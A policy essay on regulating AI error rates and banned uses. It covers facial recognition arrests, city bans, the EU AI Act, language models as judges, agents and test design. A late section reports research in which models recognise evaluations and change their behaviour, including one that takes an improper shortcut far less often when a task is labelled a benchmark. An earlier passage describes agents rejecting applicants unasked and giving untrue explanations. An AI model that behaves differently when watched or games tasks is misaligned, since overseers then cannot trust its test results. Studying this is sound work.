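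Police chiefs had raised the cut-off in 2024 after learning of the bias. This reduced the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%, and forces complained that they were losing leads. The chiefs reversed the change about a month later. The Home Office published the test results in December 2025 and said it had bought a new algorithm without significant bias. No law had set a maximum error rate, so the police, who wanted more leads, were free to choose the setting that gave more false matches.

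The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) continually tests face recognition algorithms from around the world. The best ones now miss well under 1% of the people they look for when searching a database of 12 million good mugshots. But error rates rise when the images are poor, and they differ between demographic groups. NIST's 2019 study of these differences found that many algorithms falsely matched people from some groups 10 to 100 times as often as people from others, although some of the most accurate algorithms had much smaller gaps.

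### Arrests on the strength of a match

Software with these excellent test scores can still lead to wrongful arrests. If the culprit is not in the database, everyone the software suggests is innocent. A larger database is more likely to contain someone who closely resembles the culprit. Police may then show that person's photo to a witness, who picks it out because of the same resemblance. The identification mostly repeats the software's mistake, even though it looks like independent evidence.

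In January 2020, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, outside his home on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Facial recognition software had matched a poor image from the shop's camera to his old driving licence photo. A security contractor who had seen the theft only on video then picked him from a set of photos. Police held him for about 30 hours.

By June 2026, CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* counted more than a dozen American wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. That is a small number for a country where many police departments use it, but nobody keeps a full count of the searches or the mistakes. Police do not always tell defendants that they were identified with facial recognition, and those who plead guilty may never find out.

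Some facial recognition mistakes do great harm. In July 2025, US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old Tennessee grandmother, at gunpoint while she was babysitting four children. She was jailed for six months after a facial recognition mistake and is now suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million (TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*). Her complaint alleges that police treated the match as enough to arrest her without corroborating evidence, according to *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026).

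In a Reno, Nevada, arrest case, the facial recognition match came from a casino's security system, so a limit on police software would not have covered it. Burt (2026) reports in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* that the police department's liability depends on how it trained its officers.

A Kentucky ruling may affect many such cases. Police in Florence arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud after a face recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges once he showed he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss his lawsuit. The judge held that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also refused, at this stage, to give the detective the immunity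 that often protects police officers from such lawsuits.

The department's policy already treated a match only as a lead, according to Osorio's complaint. Many other departments had the same rule. In January 2025 the Washington Post reported that 15 departments in 12 states had arrested people identified by face recognition without independent evidence connecting them to the crime.

Detroit's rule is stronger because a court can enforce it. When the city settled with Williams in June 2024, it paid him $300,000 and agreed that police may not arrest anyone based solely on a face recognition result. Police also may not arrest someone based on a photo line-up that directly follows such a search, unless they have independent and reliable evidence linking the suspect to the crime. The city also agreed to train officers in the technology's dangers, including its higher error rates for people of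 colour, and to audit every case since 2017 in which police used it to get an arrest warrant. The court can enforce the agreement for four years.

The settlement sets no maximum error rate and lets police keep the tool. It addresses the way a software error can lead a witness to make the same mistake, which neither a better algorithm nor a stricter accuracy test would reliably prevent. It would also have protected Osorio if it had applied to Florence's police, because the first check of where he was would have cleared him. It does less for people who object to police searching their faces at all.

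### What the city bans achieved

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its own government from using face recognition. Boston, Portland in Oregon, and other cities followed. San Francisco's ban covers every city department, however accurate the software is, but it cannot stop police elsewhere from running searches.

The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco police had asked outside agencies for face searches at least five times since the ban, apparently without finding anyone. Police in Austin, Texas, which had adopted its own restrictions in 2020, obtained the results of at least 13 searches through a neighbouring department. Both figures are minimums because they count only the cases reporters could find. The bans appear to have greatly reduced the use of face recognition but not ended it, since an officer who knows a colleague in the next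 town can usually get a search done there.

New Orleans banned facial recognition in December 2020 and relaxed the ban in July 2022, when the city was worried about violent crime. The new ordinance let police search for specific suspects in violent crimes if they got approval and kept records. But from early 2023, some officers received live alerts on their phones from a private network of more than 200 cameras. The Washington Post revealed this in May 2025 and linked the alerts to at least 34 arrests. The police superintendent had paused the alerts the month before. The city's safeguards applied to searches that officers requested, but the alerts came automatically.

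Virginia replaced a near-ban with an error limit. In 2021 the state barred local police from using face recognition unless the legislature specifically authorised it. A year later it allowed local police to use the technology for listed purposes, provided that the algorithm had a true positive rate of at least 98% in a relevant NIST test, with minimal differences between demographic groups.

Virginia's 98% minimum true positive rate for police facial recognition is one of the few numerical accuracy limits that any law sets for AI. The rate measures how often the software finds someone who is in the database. The minimum therefore doesn't limit the error that leads to wrongful arrests, which is suggesting an innocent person when the culprit is absent from the database. A vendor can also pass using clear photographs, while the police submit blurred stills. Virginia also forbids police to treat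 a match as sufficient grounds for an arrest, and that rule probably protects innocent people more than the 98% minimum does.

There is little direct evidence of how the bans affected crime or wrongful arrests. In 2022, the criminologist Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues linked cities' use of face recognition to larger racial disparities in arrests. In 2024, another team he led linked it to lower rates of homicide and other serious violence. Cities that buy the technology may differ from others in many ways, so neither study establishes what a ban would do.

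The bans protected people from a technology that was less accurate in 2019 than it is now, and they gave city councils control over a tool that some police departments had been using without public debate. They were least effective against officers who could borrow the tool, because violations rarely carried a serious penalty. Detroit's rule seems to offer most of a ban's protection against wrongful arrest with fewer drawbacks. But only a ban or a tight limit on what police can use the technology for helps against mass surveillance, since fewer errors make tracking people easier.

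### British and European rules

British police have used live face recognition for years without a statute written for it, relying on their general powers and on data protection, equality and human rights law. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used it unlawfully. Officers had too much discretion over where to deploy the cameras and whom to put on the watchlist, and the force had not done enough to check the software for racial or sex bias. The court did not set a limit on how much bias was acceptable.

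In December 2025 the Home Office began consulting on a dedicated legal framework, including which purposes are serious enough to justify using the technology and who should oversee the police. In January 2026, before Parliament had set either a list of permitted purposes or an error limit, the government announced plans to increase the number of vans with live cameras from 10 to 50.

The EU restricts live police searches to a few purposes under its AI Act and sets no maximum false alert rate. From December 2027, the Act's high-risk duties will add checks on individual matches. At least two competent people will generally have to confirm an identification separately before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for the police where it would be disproportionate. Police who search recordings for a particular suspect will also need approval from a court or an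 independent authority within 48 hours. They will not need approval for the first identification of a potential suspect based on objective facts directly linked to the crime, which is the kind of search that led to Williams's arrest.

The two-person check helps only if the second person looks for evidence that the first did not have. Two officers who compare the same blurred still with the same licence photo are likely to make the same mistake.

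### Language models as judges

Courts have started to use general-purpose systems without waiting for tests like NIST's. In 2025 two American federal judges, both hearing civil cases, withdrew rulings that contained serious errors and later explained that staff members had used chatbots to help draft them.

In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's language model GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied whether precedent favoured the defendant and whether the defendant was sympathetic. Sympathy swayed the judges and precedent hardly did, while GPT-4o followed precedent whether or not the defendant was sympathetic. In their 2026 follow-up, on a civil dispute about which state's law applied, GPT-5 chose the legally correct answer every time, whereas federal judges had done so only about half the time.

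In the second test, the model easily exceeds human parity. But that test had a legally correct answer, and the first test shows why judges might not accept the comparison. Some judges would defend a little sympathy as mercy, which sentencing law often allows, rather than count it as an error.

Language models can also be influenced by a defendant's dialect, which no judge should consider. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues asked several models to judge invented defendants from only a sample of their speech. The models convicted speakers of African American English 68.7% of the time and speakers of standard American English 62.1% of the time. When choosing between life in prison and death, they chose death for 27.7% of the first group and 22.8% of the second. Newer models have replaced all of those tested, and no court decides guilt this way. The experiment is still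 relevant to audits of newer models. The tested models produced positive statements when asked about Black people directly, so an audit that changed only the stated race could have missed the bias.

A regulator could limit some errors in criminal justice, such as false matches, wrong predictions about missed court dates or invented citations, because someone can eventually check them. But no later event shows whether a four-year sentence was right. The regulator would have to measure sentencing errors by disagreement with past judges, and a model that always agreed with those judges would repeat their mistakes.

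## Can a ban on a use bind a general-purpose system?

An authority can order a company to stop selling software that reads job applicants' emotions, and employers can then no longer buy it. An assistant such as ChatGPT stays on sale even if the law bans one of its uses, because most of what people do with it is legal. The ban then has to control what a clerk, recruiter or judge types into the assistant, usually with nobody watching.

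Kaminski and Selbst observe that the AI Act treats AI systems as products rather than as bureaucratic processes, but one general-purpose system can do many jobs. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) show how small the difference between two jobs can be. They classify tools that do closely related work differently:

| User | Task outside the high-risk duties | High-risk task |
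|---|---|---|
| Judge | Searching a database for family maintenance cases | Choosing precedents that fit the facts of a case |
| Judge | Improving the style of a finished ruling | Drafting the reasoning of a ruling |
| Recruiter | Converting CVs to one file format | Scoring how well each CV fits the job |
| Recruiter | Writing a job description from a list of required skills | Deciding which skills the job requires |

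A chatbot can do all eight tasks in one conversation, and a user can move from a permitted task to a high-risk one by adding a sentence.

### What the Commission expects

The bans in the AI Act cover general-purpose systems as well as purpose-built ones. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the bans, each party should take the measures it is best placed to take, given what it controls. Deployers must not use any system in a banned way or bypass its safeguards. Providers must not release a system that is "reasonably likely to behave or be directly used" in a banned way. They should build in safeguards against foreseeable misuse, as far as is feasible and proportionate, and exclude banned uses in their terms of use.

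How much a provider can do to prevent a banned use depends on the ban. A chatbot that manipulates its users does so within the conversation, so the provider can test for this before release and train the system not to do it. The bans on crime prediction, face databases, emotion recognition, sorting people by biometric data and live identification by the police each depend on a very specific purpose. The Commission accepts that a provider may have few technical ways to prevent such uses and have to rely mainly on its terms of use, its instructions and action against misuse it learns about.

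The Commission uses emotion recognition as an example. Suppose a general-purpose system can infer emotions from faces, and a manager uploads a video of a staff meeting and asks who looked resentful. Asking this is illegal, but the same question about customers is not banned, and one about a crane operator's stress may fall under the safety exception. The provider often cannot tell from the video which case applies.

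The Commission therefore suggests that the provider exclude the banned use in its terms and explain the rule in its instructions. If the provider learns that a customer is breaking the ban, it should take appropriate measures. It might learn this from a complaint, or from its own checks if it runs the system on its own platform. But those checks should not become general monitoring of customers.

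This gives providers little reason to look for violations, since a provider that does little checking will rarely learn of any. Under the Commission's reading of the ban, the manager could also avoid it by pasting in a meeting transcript, which contains no biometric data.

A provider could remove the system's ability to infer emotions altogether, but that would prevent legal uses as well as the banned one. The Commission mentions an autistic person using emotion recognition privately, which the Act does not restrict.

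### When the user becomes the provider

Under Article 25 of the Act, a company takes on a provider's duties if it changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that the system becomes high-risk, as it would if used for credit scoring or hiring. A bank that turned a chatbot into a credit scorer would have to test it, document it and declare its accuracy as if the bank had built it. A company also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

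Whether the bank has changed the purpose depends on the original purpose. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, an assistant is high-risk from the start if its provider presents it as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote them.

| How the provider presents its assistant | Who has the provider's duties if a bank scores applicants with it? |
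|---|---|
| As suitable for almost any task | The assistant's provider |
| Terms exclude credit scoring, but advertising promotes it | The assistant's provider |
| All materials clearly exclude credit scoring | The bank, if its use changes the intended purpose |

The law firm DLA Piper, in *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), reads the draft guidelines as effectively presuming that broadly marketed systems are high-risk. It notes that many providers openly market their systems for recruitment and public sector decisions. It also argues that users define the intended purpose of such a system because they choose the task. That is hard to reconcile with the Act, which defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends. The draft is not binding, so a court may have to settle the point.

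If the bank does become the provider, it will need information that only the assistant's developer has. Under the 2026 amendments by the European Parliament and Council, the developer, as the original provider, must supply technical documentation, describe known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing. But the developer doesn't have to do any of this if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The bank would then have to show that the system is accurate without a right to the developer's documentation. A cautious bank would probably abandon the plan, so the developer's exclusion of high-risk uses would work much like a ban.

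It is unclear whether a single prompt changes a system's purpose, as when a loan officer pastes in one applicant's file, and the officer may not know about Article 25. The case is clearer when an organisation sets up a permanent tool. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) lists creating an agent to sift CVs among the ways an organisation can take on a provider's duties. The Commission was preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 when it published the draft in May.

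### How the 2026 bans treat general systems

The two newest bans, on non-consensual sexual imagery and child sexual abuse material, could not target only purpose-built "nudification" apps, because general image generators can produce the same material. The European Parliament and Council therefore added separate tests for providers and users in a new paragraph 1a of Article 5.

A provider breaks these bans if its system is intended to make the material. It also breaks them if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent this reliably and to correct misuse. A user breaks the bans only by using a system for the purpose of making the material, not by producing it accidentally or using a badly protected system for something else.

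For a general-purpose system, this ban works much like a loose performance standard. The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material. The preamble seems to require less, since it treats state-of-the-art safeguards as adequate if they "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material. Neither gives a number. If a system blocks 99.99% of attempts, a million attempts still produce 100 images, and a regulator has to decide whether that counts as reliable prevention.

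The preamble suggests removing such material from training data, training the system to refuse, and filtering prompts and results. Filters can work here because software can examine an image before the user sees it. Consent is harder to check, since a picture does not show whether the person agreed to it. But a general-purpose system can refuse to make any realistic sexual image of an identifiable person without losing much of its value.

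A filter against AI hiring decisions would be much harder to build. A ranked list of five names could be a job shortlist, a football team or the characters in a novel. Even if the names clearly belong to job applicants, the filter cannot distinguish an employer choosing whom to interview from a student doing an exercise.

### What providers forbid

Providers' own rules can apply where the law has no ban. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policy barred customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas including employment, credit, housing, education and law enforcement. It also repeated several of the EU's bans, including the one on inferring emotions at work and in education. Google's December 2024 policy required human supervision for automated decisions that could seriously harm people's rights.

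Anthropic's September 2025 policy forbade using its models to decide on parole or sentencing. In areas such as finance and employment, it instead required review by a qualified professional and disclosure that AI was involved, but only where the output went to consumers. An employer's internal screening of applicants could therefore fall outside these requirements.

Apart from the rule on sentencing, these policies let AI shape decisions about people as long as a person reviews those decisions. This could cause the providers trouble in Europe, because the European Commission says human involvement does not affect whether a use is on the Act's high-risk list. A policy that allows AI hiring decisions with human review does not exclude hiring, so under the draft guidelines it would probably not keep a broadly marketed assistant from being classified as high-risk.

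Little is known about how providers enforce these rules. Their public reports on misuse have focused on hacking, fraud and covert propaganda. In one well-known case, in January 2024, OpenAI suspended the developer of a public chatbot that imitated the US presidential candidate Dean Phillips, because its rules then forbade political campaigning. A bank's use of a chatbot on loan files, by contrast, is private, and the human review that the rules require, if done, happens outside the chat. Some business customers can also arrange for a provider to keep no record of their prompts, which leaves the provider even less to check.

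### Use that nobody admits

Two rulings that US federal judges withdrew in 2025 show how a ban can fail inside a small office. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew one of them, in a securities case, after a lawyer pointed out that it contained invented quotations and misstated the results of earlier cases. Neals later told Senator Chuck Grassley, who had asked for an explanation, that an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research. Neals's office already forbade this but had told staff only orally.

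In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate replaced an order that named people who were not parties to the case and misquoted a state law. Wingate at first described the errors as clerical and declined to explain further. Three months after issuing the order, he told Senator Grassley that a law clerk had used the chatbot Perplexity to help draft it, and that the draft was issued before the usual checks.

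In both cases, people discovered the use of AI because the rulings contained glaring errors. A correct ruling would probably have raised no suspicion. Suppose court staff secretly use AI to draft 1,000 rulings. If 5% of the drafts contain an obvious error, such as an invented case, 50 drafts could expose the practice, but a better model that cuts the share to 0.1% would leave only one.

A ban of this kind therefore becomes harder to enforce as AI improves, while staff have more reason to break it. This matters less if the ban is meant only to prevent errors, because the rulings made with undetected AI use contain fewer of them. It matters much more if the ban is meant to ensure that a judge personally decides whether someone goes to prison.

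### Agents that screen people along the way

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps and can operate other software. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the goal, which the user sets, from the means, which the agent chooses. A manager might ask an agent to arrange interviews for a warehouse job by Friday. If 200 people have applied, the agent may reject 190 before it books ten interviews, although the manager never asked it to screen anyone. It may also send recorded answers to another company's tool, which rates how enthusiastic the applicants sound.

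The European Commission's draft guidelines address part of this problem. If linked steps together materially influence a decision about a person, they count as a single system, so a developer cannot avoid the high-risk duties by dividing the screening among several agents. A step that only books a meeting room can remain exempt if it is genuinely separate. But the linked steps must serve an intended high-risk purpose, so an agent sold strictly for scheduling that starts rejecting applicants to save time is a difficult case.

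The tool that rates enthusiasm is a more serious problem for the employer, because inferring applicants' emotions from their voices is illegal. The 2026 bans on sexual imagery apply to a user only if producing it was the user's purpose. The ban on emotion recognition has no such condition, so an employer might break it if its agent selects such a tool. A court would have to decide whether the employer "used" the tool without knowing about it.

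Regulation normally holds people responsible for risks they can foresee and control. Reed and colleagues argue that AI agents make both harder. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but doesn't know how customers will use it, and customers don't know those weaknesses. The agent's explanation of its choices may also be untrue. Reed and colleagues would keep the user primarily responsible but give suppliers duties that match their knowledge and control. Microsoft helped fund the research, although the proposal would give suppliers like Microsoft more duties.

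An employer can reduce the risk by limiting which tools an agent may call and requiring it to stop before it rejects anyone. A ban gives the employer a reason to set such limits, even if the employer cannot predict everything the agent will try.

### Models on the user's own computers

Some developers release models that anyone can download. These developers cannot see users' prompts, close an account or add a filter later, and users can retrain the models to stop refusing requests.

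According to the European Commission, free and open-source release does not exempt a developer from the AI Act's bans. But the developer has to do less after such a release, because the European Parliament and Council take the method of release into account when judging which corrective measures are reasonable. Their bans on sexual imagery cover only what a general-purpose system can produce without significant technical modification, so someone who retrains a well-protected model to remove its safeguards may be the only one who breaks the law.

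When a bank uses a model for decisions about loans or jobs, the model may be easier to investigate if it runs on the bank's own computers. The bank then controls the records of every prompt and answer, and an inspector can demand them without involving a technology company. The hardest case is an employee's use of a downloaded model on a private laptop, which leaves no record with the employer or the developer.

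### Binding the person who decides

A law can still forbid the decision-maker to use any AI system for the decision. Similarly, courts forbid jurors to look up a defendant online, although nearly every juror owns a phone. Some jurors do it anyway, and the judge can dismiss them or order a new trial. No court can watch every juror, but the rule is useful because many people obey it and a proven breach lets the defendant challenge the verdict.

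Judges and doctors have comparable duties to exercise their own judgement, and a serious breach can end a career. A ban on delegating a sentence or a diagnosis to AI could build on those duties. It would not require the AI provider's help, and it would apply equally to ChatGPT, a downloaded model and an agent.

This approach works best when a few identifiable professionals make the decisions and have a lot to lose. It is weaker in hiring, where almost any manager may screen applicants and no professional body can punish those who break the rules. Fining employers can partly make up for this by giving them a reason to supervise their managers.

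Logs make breaches easier to prove. A court can require its staff to use only accounts that record their prompts, and the AI Act's high-risk duties will generally require deployers to keep a system's logs for at least six months. A log could show that a clerk asked for a recommended sentence an hour before the judge announced one, but not what the clerk typed on a private phone or whether the judge would have chosen the same sentence anyway.

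If unauthorised use of AI is a ground for overturning a decision on appeal, the losing side has a reason to check the logs to see how the decision was made. The right to appeal on this ground would have to come mostly from laws other than the AI Act, such as those on court procedure, employment or data protection. Kaminski and Selbst note that the Act contains no individual right of redress, although people may be able to rely on some of its provisions in national courts.

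Investigators may also need evidence from two organizations. Suppose an employer uses an assistant from a company that also built the underlying model. Under the 2026 amendments, the EU's AI Office generally supervises that company, while a national authority supervises the employer. The company may hold the chat logs, and the employer the hiring records. The national authority can ask the AI Office to act, but the office has up to four months to say whether it will.

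### Conduct and capability

The rule for jurors is a ban on conduct. It restricts what jurors may do without changing what their phones can do. A ban on capability would forbid developers to supply a system that can do a certain thing. It could prevent harm before anyone uses the system, and a regulator would have to watch only a few companies instead of every office.

A capability ban makes sense if the ability has almost no legitimate use and developers can remove or block it without ruining the rest of the system. Producing child sexual abuse material meets both conditions fairly well, though even in this case EU law lets providers develop the ability and only bans them from releasing it without adequate safeguards. Judging a loan applicant meets neither condition, because it takes the same skills as checking a company's accounts or summarising a contract. Removing those skills would make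 the assistant useless for much ordinary work.

Many governments also have little power over what models can do. Schwab and colleagues note that countries without a leading AI developer must govern models built by foreign companies they cannot license or tax. A model's ability to make abusive images depends on the training data and safety training its developer chooses, often on another continent. But these governments can discipline their own judges and fine their own banks, and enforcing a ban on letting AI decide criminal sentences or loans takes little more than that.

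## Can an error rate be certified for a general-purpose system?

No single figure can prove that a general-purpose system rarely makes mistakes, because its error rate depends on the task, the wording of the request, the people it assesses, the tools it can use and its version. A regulator that lets banks use a chatbot to assess loan applicants can measure how often one version errs at that task in one setting, but the result may soon be out of date.

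The AI Act does not require a general error rate. Its accuracy duty covers high-risk systems, so it applies to a general-purpose model only when the model is put to a high-risk use, such as credit scoring. Reed and colleagues explain that the developer of a general-purpose model must document how it trained and tested the model and give information to companies that build on it. If the model poses systemic risks, the developer must also evaluate and reduce them and report serious incidents. The developer must record known biases in the training data, but does not have to predict how they would affect a particular bank's customers.

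### One model, many error rates

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The exam has 136 sets of four closely related questions. The researchers asked each model every question six times, then estimated the chance that it would answer all four questions in a set correctly on four attempts each. This consistency score varied greatly with the task, the settings and the model version.

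| What changed | Model | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task: from maths and rule-following to reading pictures | Gemini 4 Carbon | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Setting: from maximum reasoning effort to low | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.6% | 35.3% |
| Version: from 5.1 to 5.2 | Claude Fable | 49.7% | 73.7% |

A bank could therefore make many more mistakes than the provider's tests suggest if it chose a cheaper, low-effort setting or gave the model photographs of payslips instead of typed figures. The nine most consistent models scored 83% to 97% on sets with only text, but 64% to 89% on sets with pictures. The exam also gave the models no tools. A model that can run calculations may make fewer arithmetic mistakes, but one that can search the web may find the wrong person's debts.

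The exam probably exaggerates how often models fail in ordinary work, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Its comparisons are more useful here than its absolute scores.

When a system writes text, what counts as one error is also unclear. A letter refusing a loan might name the wrong debt, oversimplify the reason or cite a rule that doesn't exist. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) criticises regulators for concentrating on factual accuracy, which misses faults such as flattery and oversimplification. It also warns of an "accuracy paradox", in which people can trust a more accurate system more and check it less. Suppose a system makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 decisions and a loan officer catches half of them, leaving 50. If a better system makes 60 mistakes but the officer, now more trusting, catches only six, 54 remain. A test of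 the system alone would show an improvement, even though more mistakes go uncaught. The paper's argument is conceptual and does not establish how often this happens.

### The effect of wording

Loan officers will not all phrase a request in the same way. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) measured how much phrasing changes the results of a safety test, which a model passes by refusing harmful requests. The researchers took 160 requests from an existing test, ten from each of 16 categories of harm, and used software to produce 20 versions of each. The versions kept the harmful content but varied details such as the surrounding instructions, punctuation and capital letters. The researchers ran every version on 11 open models, which gave 35,200 answers, and used another language model to judge whether each answer was a proper refusal.

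Most of the models scored at least five percentage points higher with the best wording than with the worst. For Mixtral 8x7B, the difference was 20 points. If a law set a pass mark, a provider could choose a wording that let its model pass.

Some of this spread is luck, since the best and worst of 20 scores would differ a little even if wording had no systematic effect. For the typical model, about a quarter of the pairs of wordings compared differed by more than chance would explain. The models were also small by current standards, with at most 70 billion parameters, and the test measured refusals rather than wrong decisions about people. The top 12 models in the newer exam were steadier. For them, the original questions and their variants differed in difficulty by at most 4.5 points on average. But when one of these models failed any of the four questions in a set, it usually failed only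 one, so a small change could still turn a right answer into a wrong one.

Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that regulators should not rely on such tests at all. They compare the tests with car crash tests. A car that protects its passengers at 100 km/h should also protect them at lower speeds, because engineers understand the forces involved. Nobody has a comparable theory of which details affect a language model's answer, so a good score on one set of questions does not guarantee a good score on another.

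Regulators usually make decisions without complete certainty. They approve some drugs without fully understanding how they work, because trials show how they affect patients like those who will take them. A test of a chatbot could provide similar evidence if the cases were a fair sample of its future work. A bank can also make all its staff give the chatbot the same instructions, though it has less control over the wording of the letters and bank statements that applicants send.

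### Consistency and guessing

The top five models in *Humanity's First Exam* got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single try, but their average consistency score was 86%.

That does not mean they got 14% of answers wrong, because a perfect result on a set takes 16 right answers. A model with an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right would get all 16 right about 61% of the time. The real models did better because their mistakes tended to fall on the same questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions that it got right only some of the time.

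If a bank decides each application once, it can use the single-try error rate to work out how many decisions will be wrong. But consistency also matters for fairness, because two applicants with the same finances should get the same answer. A limit on the error rate would still allow a system to approve one and refuse the other by chance.

An error rate also does not show whether a system admits when it is unsure. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests models, published a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics that penalises a model for guessing instead of admitting that it doesn't know. Many tests score a wrong guess no lower than an admission of ignorance, which gives developers a reason to train models to attempt every question. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model guesses at, out of those it fails to answer correctly. In September, Artificial Analysis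 (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor.

The questions test knowledge, so these figures do not predict how often a model would guess about a borrower. Whether a model guesses or admits doubt would still matter in a bank, because a loan officer who reads "I can't tell from this file" can look for more evidence, while a confident wrong answer gives the officer no reason to check.

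### Engines that passed the test

Even a well-designed test can mislead if a product behaves differently during testing. American limits on vehicle emissions are performance standards, and Coglianese and Nash's *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* describes two scandals in which engines met the limits in the laboratory but exceeded them on the road.

In the 1990s, manufacturers of heavy truck engines had to pass a laboratory test that averaged emissions over more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque. Their engines passed, but after a truck had been on the open road for a while, the engine's computer changed the fuel mix to make the engine more responsive, which increased pollution. The trucks emitted more than a million excess tons of nitrogen oxides, which may have contributed to over 4,100 early deaths. The US Environmental Protection Agency sued the manufacturers in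 1998. They denied installing illegal "defeat devices" but agreed to pay $83 million.

Volkswagen did much the same with its diesel cars for nearly seven years. The cars' computers apparently detected laboratory equipment and kept emissions low while it was connected. On the road, the cars polluted at more than 40 times the legal limit. The law already banned defeat devices, but regulators were slow to find this one. The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* credits the discovery to a small non-profit group, which paid a university researcher to test two cars on the road.

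Coglianese and Nash's *The Law of the Test* (2017) attributes the gaming of performance standards partly to the flexibility that makes them attractive. A firm that can choose how to meet a standard can also look for ways to pass the test without achieving its purpose.

A test can also fail when nobody cheats. The first American airbags met their safety standard and saved many lives, but they also killed children and small adults in otherwise minor crashes. The required test used dummies the size of an average man, so manufacturers designed airbags that inflated with enough force for a body of that size. Regulators later added dummies of other sizes. A credit system tested only on people with long credit histories could similarly misjudge people with little credit history.

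### Models that recognise a test

A language model can sometimes detect that it is being tested, perhaps because the situation looks artificial. Researchers call this *evaluation awareness*. It can arise without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to detect emissions tests.

Anthropic has looked inside its models for signs of evaluation awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the company's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models ranged from 32% to 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic does not report how much the models' behaviour changed, or whether it got better or worse.

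One small experiment suggests that describing a task as a test can greatly change how often a model misbehaves. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting but improper shortcut. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the share of runs in which the model took the shortcut from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison used a single, obviously artificial task.

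Unlike Volkswagen's cars, which looked cleaner in tests than they were, an AI model can look less safe in tests than it is in practice. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed its results substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving them in opposite directions. A model can therefore do worse in a test because it misunderstands what is being measured.

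These findings concern how agents behave, not how well they predict repayment. Recognising a credit test doesn't tell a model which applicants will repay, so it has less opportunity to improve its score. The problem may be worse in audits for bias, because an invented application with a stereotypical name could look like a test. Checking real decisions would help, but that may also be getting harder. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that allow AI systems to be monitored are weakening.

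### When every lender makes the same mistake

A model can meet an error limit at every bank that uses it and still do more harm than one would expect from the limit. Suppose ten lenders each wrongly refuse one in ten of the people who would repay. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten refuse such a person is one in ten billion. The chance rises to one in ten if they all use one model that always gives the same answer.

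The table shows what happens to 10,000 good borrowers. In the middle column, every lender refuses the same 500 people, and each also refuses another 500 independently.

| Good borrowers refused | Independent errors | Half of errors shared | One shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| By any one lender | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| By at least one of the ten | 6,513 | 4,468 | 1,000 |
| By the first three they try | 10 | 501 | 1,000 |
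| By all ten | 0 | 500 | 1,000 |

The lenders make the same total number of mistakes whether or not they share a model, and sharing one reduces the number of people who could be wrongly refused, from 6,513 to 1,000. But most people need only one loan, so a single refusal does limited harm if another lender approves them. With a shared model, 1,000 good borrowers cannot get a loan from anyone, although every lender meets a 10% limit.

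The first and last columns are extremes. Loan officers who read the same credit report will make some of the same mistakes, so human errors are not independent either. Banks that share a model may give it different instructions or cut-offs, and its output may vary between runs.

Buying models from different companies may help less than it seems. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on one set of four questions about space and position. Fifteen of the models failed the same question, with 78 failures in 108 tries in total, while the other three questions together produced only 11 failures. The researchers chose questions that models from these same companies had failed before, which may exaggerate the overlap, but models from competing firms clearly share some weaknesses.

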